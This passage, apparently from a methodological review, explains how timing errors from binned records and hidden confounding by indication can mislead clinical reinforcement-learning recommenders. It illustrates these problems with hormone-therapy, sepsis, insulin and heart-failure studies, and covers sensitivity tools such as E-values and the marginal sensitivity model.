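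*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) then reported on a randomised trial of 16,608 women. The investigators stopped it early, after an average of 5.2 years, because of breast cancer and because the overall harms exceeded the benefits. The treated women also had more heart disease. Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003) gave the final figures in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* and found that the excess was clearest in the first year.

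In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who started estrogen plus progestin with women who did not. In the table, a ratio above 1 means more heart disease among the women on hormones.

| Source | Comparison | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grodstein and colleagues | Current users of estrogen plus progestin against never-users | 0.64 (0.49–0.85) |
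| Grodstein and colleagues | Users of any hormones for less than a year, as recorded, against never-users | 0.40 (0.21–0.77) |
| Manson and colleagues | Women assigned to hormones against placebo, whole trial | 1.24 (1.00–1.54) |
| Manson and colleagues | The same, first year | 1.81 (1.09–3.01) |
| Hernán and colleagues | Starters against non-starters, first two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
| Hernán and colleagues | The same, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |

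The cohort study and the trial disagree most about the first year, when the cohort study found a 60% lower risk and the trial found an 81% higher one. The timing of the cohort study's questionnaires helps to explain the difference. Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman for two years at a time by what she had reported at the start of the period. A woman who began hormones a month after returning her form and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire would have counted as a non-user. Those recorded as new users had already been taking hormones for some time without a heart attack. They contributed only about 8% of the current users' follow-up and nine coronary events, and Grodstein and colleagues warned that they could say little about the first months of use.

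Starting follow-up when women started the drug removed most of the apparent protection, but the results agree with the trial less closely than is usually implied. The estimate for the first two years is compatible with anything from no effect to a doubling of risk, and the estimate for the whole follow-up is close to no effect. Hernán and colleagues nonetheless judged their results similar to the trial's, and attributed the remaining discrepancies largely to how long the women had been past menopause and how long each study followed them. In the nurses' data, the ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

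### States that contain the future

A recommender that gives advice repeatedly has a time zero at every decision. Hospital readings come at irregular intervals, minutes or hours apart, so developers usually cut each stay into equal windows and average the readings in each one, which is called binning. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour windows, a convention they trace to the AI Clinician. The treatments given within a window become the action, and the readings become the state.

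If the state and the action come from the same time window, the state can include measurements taken after the action. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at 08:10, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 08:30, and the pressure is 75 at 10:00 and 80 at 11:30. The average from 08:00 to 12:00 is 70, so the dataset shows a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with a pressure of 70, when the doctor saw 55.

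An invented example shows what a model could learn from such data. Of 200 patients with equally low blood pressure, half get a vasopressor. The drug restores normal pressure in 60 of the 100 treated patients, and pressure returns to normal without it in 20 of the 100 untreated patients. Whether or not they got the drug, 90% of patients whose pressure returns to normal survive, compared with 40% of the others.

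| Blood pressure at the end of the window | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54 of 60 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Still low | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All patients | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The drug raises survival by 20 percentage points. But if the recorded state is the blood pressure at the end of the window, the model compares patients within the first two rows, where the drug makes no difference. If the drug had any side effect, the model would recommend against it. Exchangeability held among these patients given what the doctors knew before treatment, but it may not hold given a reading the treatment has already changed. If some unrecorded factor affects both blood pressure and survival, the error can go in either direction.

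Sun and Tang avoid this with an alignment taken from earlier work by Tang and others. Each window has length $\Delta t$, and window $k$ runs from $t_k$ to $t_{k+1}$. The state $s_k$ summarises everything observed up to $t_{k+1}$. The action $a_k$ is the treatment given in the next window, from $t_{k+1}$ to $t_{k+2}$, so the state is complete before the action begins.

### Why shifting the window is not enough

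This alignment has its own drawback. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions for cases where a high blood glucose reading led to more insulin or a low one to less. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one, so the reading and the response usually fall into the same window. Because the state is taken from the previous window, the reading that prompted the dose then appears in the data as a result of the dose.

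Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of such pairs, and more often with wider windows. It is common because a reading and the response to it usually fall in the same window. In a rough calculation that assumes a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a window and the response comes 14 minutes later, both fall in the same one-hour window 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many dangerously high or low readings and merged separate dose changes into one.

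To see whether this matters for patients, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies, altering it so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. A reasonably competent but imperfect simulated clinician generated the records. Frost's team trained three learning algorithms on the original records and on three altered versions, then used the resulting models to treat virtual patients who were not in the training data.

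The two algorithms that try to improve on the clinician both did so when trained on the original records. Every model trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than models trained on the original records. Two-hour windows gave intermediate results. When the team instead split each long-held dose into a series of separate ten-minute decisions, only one algorithm improved on the clinician, by a modest amount.

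The team also applied fitted Q-evaluation, a standard form of off-policy evaluation in which a second model learns to predict a policy's long-run score from the records. Its predictions were reasonably accurate with the original records, but with binned records it predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved.

The simulator probably exaggerates the problem in some respects. Its decisions came at random times, whereas a doctor acts sooner when a patient deteriorates, and it recorded fewer kinds of information than a hospital does. Decisions came about every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window merged nearly four of them. The experiment is still worrying because binning is widespread. In Frost and colleagues' review of 50 healthcare studies using this kind of learning, 43 resampled their data into regular steps, and 45 evaluated their models only on historical records.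 These counts do not show how many studies also took the state and the action from the same window.

Shorter windows may help. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients. Policies learned with one- and two-hour windows did best overall in one of two training setups, but the pattern differed in the other. The policies were also scored on historical records, so the results cannot establish which would do best at the bedside. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals and using a learning method that lets decisions last for different lengths of time, as their best models did.

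### Why a held-out test set cannot reveal the error

Developers normally guard against false results by testing a model on patients it has not learned from. Frost and colleagues did this too, and the predictions were still far too high. Such a test shows whether a model has memorised quirks of its training patients, but it cannot detect a mistake that the developers made in preparing both sets of records. In the vasopressor example, the records of a thousand new patients, prepared in the same way, would again show no benefit in either row.

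Any error in how the AI Clinician's states were put together would carry over to tests at other hospitals, because its developers had to convert the test admissions into the same kind of states before they could score its doses.

More data does not help either. Suppose 100 patients had steady blood glucose for four hours and another 100 swung between very low and very high, but both groups had the same average. After binning, the two groups look identical. Doctors gave a dose to 80 of the steady patients, of whom 90% recovered, and to 20 of the others, of whom 30% recovered. The binned records show 78 recoveries among 100 treated patients. But if all 200 patients had received the dose and each group had recovered at the same rate, only 60% would have recovered. A test set of a million patients would still give 78%, with a narrower confidence interval.

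Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that, for a single decision, records that merge several histories can guarantee a correct policy value only if the ratio $\pi(a \mid h)/\mu(a \mid h)$ is the same for all the merged histories. Here $\mu(a \mid h)$ is the probability that doctors gave treatment $a$ to a patient with history $h$, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy would. In the glucose example, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the steady patients and 1/0.2 = 5 for the others. Although the policy treats both groups alike, its value can't be recovered from records that merge them, because the doctors treated the two groups at different rates.

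The theorem covers merged histories, so applying it to readings in the wrong order is an inference. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require keeping every detail. Lee and colleagues added a label with up to 64 values to merged records from KuaiRec, a video-recommendation dataset, and this narrowed the range of possible answers when comparing two policies by a median of 93%. But someone has to create the label while the full histories are still available.

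### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor therefore needs the original timestamped records as well as the developers' finished dataset. The auditor can use Frost and colleagues' measurements as checks, counting how often a reading and the response to it fall in the same window, how many dangerous readings are hidden by a normal average, and how many windows contain more than one change of treatment. The other checks below follow from the definition of time zero and are not a published standard.

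For each recommendation in the evaluation, the auditor can compare the time of the latest reading in the state with the time of the first treatment in the action. Any reading in the state that came after that treatment is an error. A reading should be timed from when the doctor could see the result, which for a blood test may be an hour after the sample was taken. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) applies a similar rule to an exercise programme. If a participant's answer to the morning questionnaire arrives after that morning's decision, the system can use it only for later decisions.

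The auditor also checks eligibility by listing every reason the developers excluded a patient and marking those that nobody could have known at time zero, such as a stay that turned out to be too short or a diagnosis made the next day. The auditor separately counts deaths between time zero and the moment that determines a patient's treatment group. If nearly all of them are in one group, immortal time is the likely reason.

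The auditor can also easily shift the windows by an hour. Whether they start at 08:00 or 09:00 is arbitrary, so if many recommendations change, the model is responding to how the data were prepared. Sun and Tang offer a related check, a method for testing a policy on windows of a different length from those it was trained on.

The most direct test is to replay the original records in order, give the model only what was available at each decision, and compare its advice with the recommendations that the developers scored. If the two differ, the published estimate describes a policy that no hospital could use. Even a replay relies on accurate timestamps. If nurses enter doses an hour after giving them, the original records will already be in the wrong order, so the auditor should compare a sample of entries with an independent source, such as infusion pump logs.

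## Did clinicians act on something the model cannot see?

Even accurate records may not show why a doctor treated one patient and not another. If the unrecorded reason also affects patients' outcomes, exchangeability fails, and a recommender trained on those records can learn that a helpful treatment is harmful, or the reverse. In medicine this is often confounding by indication, in which the condition that leads a doctor to prescribe a drug also makes the patient more likely to die.

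### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 500 with severe cases and 500 with mild ones. A drug cuts deaths from 40% to 30% among the severe cases and from 10% to 5% among the mild ones. Doctors can see which cases are severe, and they give the drug to 80% of those but only 20% of the mild ones.

| | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
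| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All patients | 125 of 500 (25%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

The drug helps both groups, but it looks deadly in the bottom row because four-fifths of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with a fifth of the untreated patients.

If the records include severity, adjusting for it recovers the true effect of treatment. Half the patients are severe, so mortality would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% if everyone were treated and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% if no one were. Weighting gives the same answer. Severe patients had an 80% chance of treatment and mild patients 20%, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients and each treated mild patient as 1/0.2 = 5. The treated group then has 120 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 175 deaths in a weighted population of 1,000, or 17.5%.

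Without data on severity, a recommender can learn only from the bottom row, and it learns to withhold the drug from everyone. An evaluation on the same records would support this advice, predicting 16% mortality against 20.5% under the doctors' own decisions, or 45 lives saved per 1,000 patients. In reality, mortality would rise to 25%, or 45 more deaths per 1,000. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that standard methods for learning policies assume that nothing unrecorded affects both treatment and outcome, and can produce harmful policies when something does.

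As with the merged glucose records, more data would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. With a million patients, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's apparent harm would run from 8.8 to 9.2 percentage points, while the true effect is a benefit of 7.5 points. A larger model would not fix this either, because it is trained to predict mortality from the treatment and the recorded features, and the correct predictions here are 25% with the drug and 16% without it.

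### When something else in the record hints at severity

A larger model could help if other entries in the record show who is severely ill. Gutman and colleagues accept a good proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one. Their example is using two blood measurements, haematocrit and haemoglobin, to indicate how much fluid a heart failure patient is retaining.

The example above shows how good a proxy may need to be. Suppose the records contain a blood test that classifies a certain share of both severe and mild patients correctly, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with treatment or survival. Adjusting for the test instead of for severity gives these estimates:

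| Patients the test classifies correctly | Estimated mortality if all are treated | Estimated mortality if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| 80% | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| 90% | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| 95% | 19.5% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

With a proxy test that is right for 80% of patients, the drug still looks harmful. At 90%, the drug appears to do almost nothing, and even at 95% the analysis finds less than half of the real benefit. These figures depend on how strongly doctors favour severe patients, and several proxies together can do better than one. An auditor should check how closely a proxy tracks what the doctors saw, as well as whether one exists.

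### Small biases over many decisions

A recommender such as the AI Clinician advises on the same patient repeatedly, and hidden confounding can build up with each decision. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a treatment that has no effect. Half the patients will do well and half badly whatever anyone does, and the doctor has an unrecorded hint about which patients will do well.

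Suppose the hint is weak, so that at each decision the doctor treats 55% of the patients who will do well and 45% of the others. To estimate the value of always treating, an analyst relies on patients who got the treatment every time. After one decision, 55% of them were going to do well anyway. Each further treatment multiplies the odds by 55/45. After six decisions, which is one day of four-hour blocks, the share is 77%. After 18, the most the AI Clinician's training data contained for any patient, it is 97%, compared with 3% among patients who never got the treatment. The analyst would conclude that a useless treatment almost guarantees a good outcome, and unlimited data would not correct the mistake.

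The problem is smaller if the hidden factor affects only one decision, because the bias then does not multiply. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of the first antibiotics for sepsis. Emergency patients often have no earlier records at the hospital, and an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. After that, they assume, a trained team follows standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. This assumption is harder to defend for fluids. Habli and colleagues say a doctor can see signs of excess fluid at the bedside, and these signs may influence every dose.

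### Two heart failure drugs

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, tested how much bias adjustment can remove when the data are real records. They chose two drugs whose effects randomised trials had already measured. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, reduce deaths in patients whose hearts pump out too little blood with each beat. Digoxin does not appear to change mortality. *Digoxin Revisited* reports that 34.8% of patients on digoxin died in the main trial, DIG, compared with 35.1% of those on placebo.

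Fan's team used British general practice records covering about a fifth of the population, linked to hospital admissions and death registrations. They emulated a new trial every month from 2010 to the start of 2015. Patients could enter if they had this form of heart failure and no prescription for the drug in the previous year. Those who started the drug that month were the treatment group, and the rest were the usual-care group. The team compared deaths over the next two years. Eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up were therefore all set in the same month. The beta-blocker trials included 8,076 starters and 409,254 non-starters, and the digoxin trials included 4,377 starters and 1,673,826 non-starters. Patients could enter again in later months, so these totals very probably count many people more than once.

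Three of the four methods adjusted for the same 39 features, such as age, blood pressure, other diseases and other medicines. The first, matching, paired each starter with a non-starter who had a similar propensity score. The second was weighting, and the third was a doubly robust method called targeted maximum likelihood estimation. The fourth used a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which learned what predicted treatment and death from each patient's whole record up to the start of follow-up. *Targeted-BEHRT* (Rao, Mamouei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this model as a way to draw causal conclusions from detailed health records. Two of the model's developers supervised the new study, so they were testing their own method.

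In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths among patients on the drug. The last two rows show ratios of risks, and the other observational estimates are ratios of death rates.

| Source of estimate | Beta-blockers (95% confidence interval) | Digoxin (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.69 (0.54–0.88) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 (1.06–1.21) | 2.05 (1.92–2.20) |
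| Matching | 1.03 (0.93–1.13) | 1.29 (1.17–1.43) |
| Weighting | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 2.30 (2.04–2.60) |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) | 1.28 (1.25–1.30) |
| Transformer | 1.16 (1.03–1.28) | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

None of the methods showed that beta-blockers reduce mortality, and all of them made digoxin look harmful. The weighted estimates for both drugs were further from the trial results than the unadjusted ones. Fan and colleagues estimated average effects and did not build a recommender, but a recommender that used these estimates without correction would advise against beta-blockers, which cut mortality by about 30% in trials.

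The Transformer separated patients who got a drug from those who did not more sharply than the standard model did, so it captured more information about how doctors prescribe. But its estimates were no closer to the trials. The methods' estimates apply to slightly different populations, so the table cannot be used to rank them, but nothing in it suggests that using the whole record solved the problem.

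### Was hidden confounding to blame?

To check that the methods worked, Fan's team kept the real patients' features and simulated the treatments and deaths. Five recorded diseases influenced both, and the true ratio was 0.61. The unadjusted estimate was 1.20. When the methods could adjust for all five diseases, weighting gave 0.61, matching 0.63, the Transformer 0.64 and targeted maximum likelihood 0.66. When the team withheld two of the diseases, the weighting estimate rose to 0.78 and the targeted maximum likelihood estimate to 0.75.

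The Transformer's estimate stayed at 0.64, but the team had withheld the two diseases only from the other methods' feature lists, and the Transformer still had the full record. The simulation therefore shows that the Transformer can find a confounder that analysts forgot to list, but not what happens when nobody recorded the confounder. Shishir Rao, one of the study's supervisors, drew the same distinction in a statement from Oxford's Nuffield Department of Women's and Reproductive Health: "you cannot compute your way to information that was never recorded."

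A simple simulation with five confounders cannot prove that hidden confounding caused the failure on real data. The emulations differed from the trials in other ways. For example, all the patients in the DIG trial had a regular heart rhythm, whereas 87% of those starting digoxin in the British records had atrial fibrillation, an irregular one. But the apparent harm was substantially larger among patients without atrial fibrillation, who were more like the trial's, and it should have been smaller if this mismatch explained the result.

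Confounding by indication fits the evidence better. The standard grade for how much heart failure limits a patient's daily life was missing for over 95% of patients, so the team could not adjust for it. They expected other entries to stand in for severity, but the proxy table above gives reason to doubt that. Heart rate was missing for 58% of the beta-blocker group. Patients starting a beta-blocker were more likely to be on diuretics already (67% against 52%), which suggests that many had worse symptoms than the non-starters.

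This kind of confounding has misled researchers about digoxin before. *Cardiac glycosides in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction*, a review of trials of digoxin and related drugs, excludes observational studies because doctors tend to give digoxin to sicker patients and adjustment cannot fully remove the difference. *Residual confounding in observational studies* (Boorsma, Rienstra and colleagues, 2019) discusses a reanalysis of the DIG trial. In that reanalysis, patients prescribed digoxin by a doctor had a worse prognosis even after adjustment for the trial's measurements, which were far more thorough than a general practice's.

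### How auditors argue for exchangeability

Since no test can confirm exchangeability, developers have to argue for it, and an auditor has to judge the argument. A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, can help. In the severity example, one arrow runs from severity to the drug and another from severity to death. These arrows link the drug to death even if the drug does nothing, and adjusting for severity blocks that link. Clinicians help draw the diagram, which should include the factors that influenced their decisions, even those missing from the database.

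A complete diagram of several hundred variables is rarely practical, so Gutman and colleagues offer a shorter procedure. For each variable, the team asks whether the treatment could have affected it, whether it influenced the treatment and whether it influences the outcome. The answers determine what to do with it:

- If the treatment could have affected the variable, leave it out.
- If it influenced both treatment and outcome, it is a potential confounder and the analysis must include it.
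- If it influences only the outcome, include it to make the estimate more precise.
- If it influenced only the treatment, leave it out.

The last rule applies when, for example, some patients got the drug only because an enthusiastic doctor was on duty. This variation in treatment is useful because it is unrelated to how ill the patients were. Adjusting for the duty rota removes it, so the remaining differences in treatment depend more on what the doctors saw but did not record. A model that searches the record for anything that predicts treatment can pick up variables like the rota as easily as confounders. That might be one reason why the Transformer's sharper predictions did not help, although Fan and colleagues did not test this.

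The diagram depends on interviews with clinicians. Gutman's team had an unusual advantage in their kidney study because the hospital ran its own record system and its doctors had created forms for collecting data on these patients. The team also asked the clinicians whether the features that best predicted past treatment made sense to them. A feature that surprises clinicians may point to an error in the data or to a reason they forgot to mention. An auditor could go further and ask doctors why pairs of patients with similar records got different treatments. If the answer is often "she looked worse", the records are missing a confounder.

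Gutman and colleagues' precondition that no guideline settles the decision also helps here, since similar patients may then get different treatment simply because their doctors differ. A small earlier study at an Israeli hospital had found remarkable variation in how doctors managed heart failure patients with kidney injury. Variation alone is not enough, though, because without a guideline a doctor may rely on a personal impression of the patient, and the variation then reflects prognosis. If doctors instead disagree out of habit, the treated and untreated patients will be alike. Developers should therefore be able to say where the variation comes from, such as shift patterns or different habits at different hospitals.

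Comparing two active drugs is usually safer than comparing a drug with nothing, as Fan and colleagues point out, because both groups of patients have reached a similar point in their care. But Vart notes that patients starting two alternative types of diabetes drug still often differ in frailty and disease severity.

### Can anyone list what the doctors considered?

Gutman and colleagues give a reason to think developers can identify the confounders. Thousands of things affect whether a patient survives, but only those that also influenced the treatment can confound the comparison. A trained person chose the treatment, and people typically weigh a limited number of factors. The developers can therefore ask for a short list of what doctors knew and used when they made that choice, and do not need to know everything about heart failure. Gutman and colleagues add that the list should allow for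 influences the doctors were not aware of.

Even if doctors weigh only a few factors, the most important ones may be missing from the records. Vart lists frailty, symptoms, cognitive impairment, the patient's preferences and the doctor's tolerance of risk as factors that influence treatment but are often absent from databases. When doctors consider a statin for an older person, for example, they think about how long that person is likely to live. Namkoong and colleagues note that doctors rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, little of which ends up as coded data. A doctor may think of "looks frail" as a single factor although it sums up dozens of cues, so the records may miss what mattered even though doctors can attend to only a few factors at once.

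Factors that do appear in the records may be recorded unreliably. Vart cites an analysis of smoking data at a New York hospital in which 36.4% of entries were "unknown" and 54.5% of patients had an implausible change in recorded status, such as from current smoker to never having smoked. A developer could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that the model adjusts for smoking even if much of the confounding by smoking remained.

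The failure in the British records does not refute Gutman's argument for the kidney study. Fan's team took their 39 features from earlier research and used a national database that lacked the main measure of severity. Gutman's team asked the doctors at one hospital which factors they considered, and found all of them in the hospital's records. But this check relies on doctors' accounts of their own reasoning about decisions made between 2004 and 2015. It also shows only that the hospital had a place to record each factor, not that staff filled it in accurately.

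Analysts have to argue for exchangeability separately for each decision and each database. The argument is most believable when the decision depends mainly on laboratory results that the doctor and the model both have, and least believable when the decision is whether to treat a frail patient at all. A hospital that plans to train a recommender could strengthen the argument by asking doctors to record, when they decide, how ill they think the patient is and why they chose the treatment. For existing records, analysts can only use negative controls to look for signs of hidden confounding, or sensitivity analysis to calculate how much hidden confounding would overturn the result.

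## Can hidden confounding be detected or bounded?

In the severity example, 25% of patients died with the drug and 16% without it, although the drug saved lives. The same 1,000 records could have come from a hospital where doctors tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, and where the drug caused 9 extra deaths per 100 patients treated. Exchangeability fails in the first hospital and holds in the second, but an auditor cannot work out from the records alone which hospital they came from. The auditor can still calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result, or use outside knowledge, such as knowing an outcome that the treatment cannot affect.

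### The E-value

In 1959, Cornfield and others considered whether an unknown trait made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so if smoking had no effect, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes this argument as the origin of the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017.

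Let $RR$ be the observed risk ratio, which is the risk of the outcome with treatment divided by the risk without it. Suppose a hidden factor is $r_1$ times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and raises the risk of the outcome by up to $r_2$ times. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) gives the most by which such a factor can inflate the risk ratio:

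$$B = \frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 + r_2 - 1}$$

The E-value is the strength at which a factor equally linked to treatment and outcome could account for the whole association. Setting $r_1 = r_2 = E$ and $B = RR$ gives $E^2 - 2RR \cdot E + RR = 0$, and the larger solution is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

The formula applies to ratios above 1. As *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, analysts first invert the ratio if a treatment appears protective, and they also have to convert odds ratios and hazard ratios if the outcome is common.

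In the severity example, the risk ratio is 25/16 = 1.56 and the E-value is 2.5. Severity's associations with treatment and death were both well above 2.5. Severe cases were four times as common among treated patients, and severity multiplied the risk of death by six with the drug and by four without it. By the formula for $B$, such a factor can inflate a risk ratio by up to 2.67 times. Here it inflated the true ratio of 0.7 by 2.2 times, to 1.56.

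### How people misread it

With an E-value of 2.5, a hidden confounder could still explain the result if its link to either treatment or death is weaker than 2.5, provided the other link is strong enough. For example, a confounder four times as common among treated patients would only have to multiply the risk of death by 1.9.

The E-value does not measure how likely it is that a hidden factor strong enough to explain the association exists. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) points out that showing a factor above the threshold could explain the association does not show that it does. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, say that they have never proposed cut-offs for a large or small value, because the answer depends on the treatment, the outcome and what the analysts have already adjusted for. Several hidden factors acting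 together can explain away an association even when its E-value is large.

Some researchers use a cut-off anyway. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, states that E-values above 1.25 are generally considered to indicate causal effects. A risk ratio of only 1.04 has an E-value of about 1.25, so this rule would treat a 4% difference in risk as evidence of causation.

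VanderWeele and Mathur also discuss a survey of 87 articles that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific confounder that the analysis might have missed, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval. Analysts calculate the interval's E-value from the limit closer to no effect. If the interval includes a risk ratio of 1, that E-value is 1, because the data are compatible with no effect even without hidden confounding.

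A single E-value for a drug's average effect is also too coarse for checking a recommender, because the advice for a particular group of patients may be sensitive to hidden confounding even when the average effect is robust to it.

### From doctors' choices to policy value

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, can bound the value of a whole policy. Let $e(x)$ be the propensity score that analysts estimate from the records, and let $e(x,u)$ be the true probability of treatment, which also depends on a hidden factor $u$. The model assumes that

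$$\frac{1}{L} \le \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \le L$$

*Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) assumes that learning the hidden factor would change a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of $L$. If $L = 1$, there is no hidden confounding.

Suppose the estimated propensity score $e(x)$ is 0.5 and $L = 2$. The estimated odds are 1, so the true odds lie between 1/2 and 2, and the true probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3. A weighted analysis normally counts each treated patient as 1/0.5 = 2 patients, but the correct weight could be anything from 1.5 to 3. *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for Balancing Weights* (2021) gives the same limits with the formulas $1 + (1/e(x) - 1)/L$ and $1 + (1/e(x) - 1)L$.

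These weights give an interval for policy value. In the severity example, the recommender advises withholding the drug from everyone. The 500 untreated patients are half the total, so each normally counts as two, and their 80 deaths become 160 per 1,000. With $L = 2$, each patient who died could count as three, giving 240 deaths. The 420 survivors would represent the other 760 patients, or about 1.8 each, which is within the permitted range. If each patient who died counted as 1.5, there would be 120 deaths.

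| Assumed $L$ | Mortality if doctors withheld the drug from everyone | Clearly better than the doctors' 20.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | Yes |
| 1.56 | 13.1% to 20.5% | Borderline |
| 2 | 12% to 24% | No |
| 4 | 10% to 40% | No |

Analysts commonly raise $L$ until the estimate crosses some threshold, and use that critical value of $L$ as a measure of robustness, according to *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024). For a recommender, the natural threshold is current practice, which here gives a critical value of 1.56. If confounding stronger than the critical value is plausible, the developers should withdraw the recommendation and let the model defer. Hess and colleagues prove that if a policy still does better than standard care in the worst case allowed by the assumed bound on confounding, after a margin for sampling error, it is very likely to be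 a real improvement, provided that bound is correct.

That proviso matters in this example. Doctors treated severe cases with probability 0.8, which is odds of 4 instead of 1, so the correct $L$ is 4. True mortality without the drug is 25%, which is outside the interval for $L = 2$. The interval for $L = 4$ contains the true value, but it runs from 10% to 40%, which is too wide to show which policy to choose.

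### How large should the bound be?

The records do not determine $L$. *A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (2023) lists the lack of a plausible range for $L$ and the dependence on a correctly specified propensity model as weaknesses of the method.

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) suggest removing each recorded feature in turn to see how much the odds of treatment change. Experts can then judge whether an unrecorded factor might matter as much. For most features in data on hormone therapy, removal changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but removing age changed them more. The comparison is useful only if the missing factor resembles the recorded ones. In the British heart failure records, the missing severity grade may have influenced doctors more than anything in the database.

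When eligibility for a treatment was random, analysts can instead choose $L$ by comparison with bounds based on that randomness, as *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) does for a job-training programme. Most hospital records have no such random element. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions. An auditor could ask them, "If two patients had identical records, how much could what you saw at the bedside change the odds that you would treat them?"

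Choosing a large $L$ to be safe can lead to a policy that treats too few patients. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, and tested them on 13,594 women from its randomised trial. The outcome combined real blood pressure readings with an invented benefit of hormone therapy, whose size they could vary. When the benefit was moderate, policies that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while cautious policies, which allowed for it, did better than treating nobody for some values of the bound. When the benefit was large, the cautious policies treated too few women and did worse than the policies that assumed no hidden confounding.

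Hess and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations. With a true bound of 2, an ordinary weighted method improved the outcome score by 1.31 over random treatment, while their cautious method improved it by 1.12. With a bound of 6, the ordinary method's gain fell to 0.09 and the cautious method's to 0.89.

They also tested their method on data from a stroke trial with four treatment groups. To create confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Their policy performed best with the bound set to 24, although by a rough calculation the deletions correspond to a bound of about 2. The best-performing setting is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much confounding exists.

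### Bounds over many decisions

When a recommender advises repeatedly, a patient's weight is the product of the weights for each decision, so the uncertainty compounds. Suppose the propensity score is 0.5 and $L$ is 2 at each of six decisions. A patient who received the policy's choice every time would normally have a weight of $2^6 = 64$, but the correct weight could be anywhere from $1.5^6 \approx 11$ to $3^6 = 729$.

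Namkoong and colleagues get a narrower range when hidden confounding affects only one known decision, as they assume for the first antibiotics in sepsis. They use $\Gamma$ to limit how much the odds of treatment can differ between two patients with the same history but different hidden factors. $\Gamma$ is not interchangeable with $L$, which compares the true odds with the estimated odds. In a simulation of the sepsis case with five decisions, the true $\Gamma$ was 5. A simple bound could show that giving antibiotics was better only up to an assumed $\Gamma$ of 1.75, while their method could do so up to 5.6.

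The second simulation compared two therapy programmes for children with autism who speak little. An ordinary evaluation favoured the worse one when the true $\Gamma$ was only 2. The new bound showed that hidden confounding might explain all of that programme's apparent advantage.

Namkoong and colleagues could not reliably solve the optimisation problem that arises with even two to five confounded decisions. They still recommend the analysis that assumes only one confounded decision, because a policy that fails it would also fail if more decisions were confounded. Passing it is not enough for a recommender such as the AI Clinician, where hidden factors may influence every dose.

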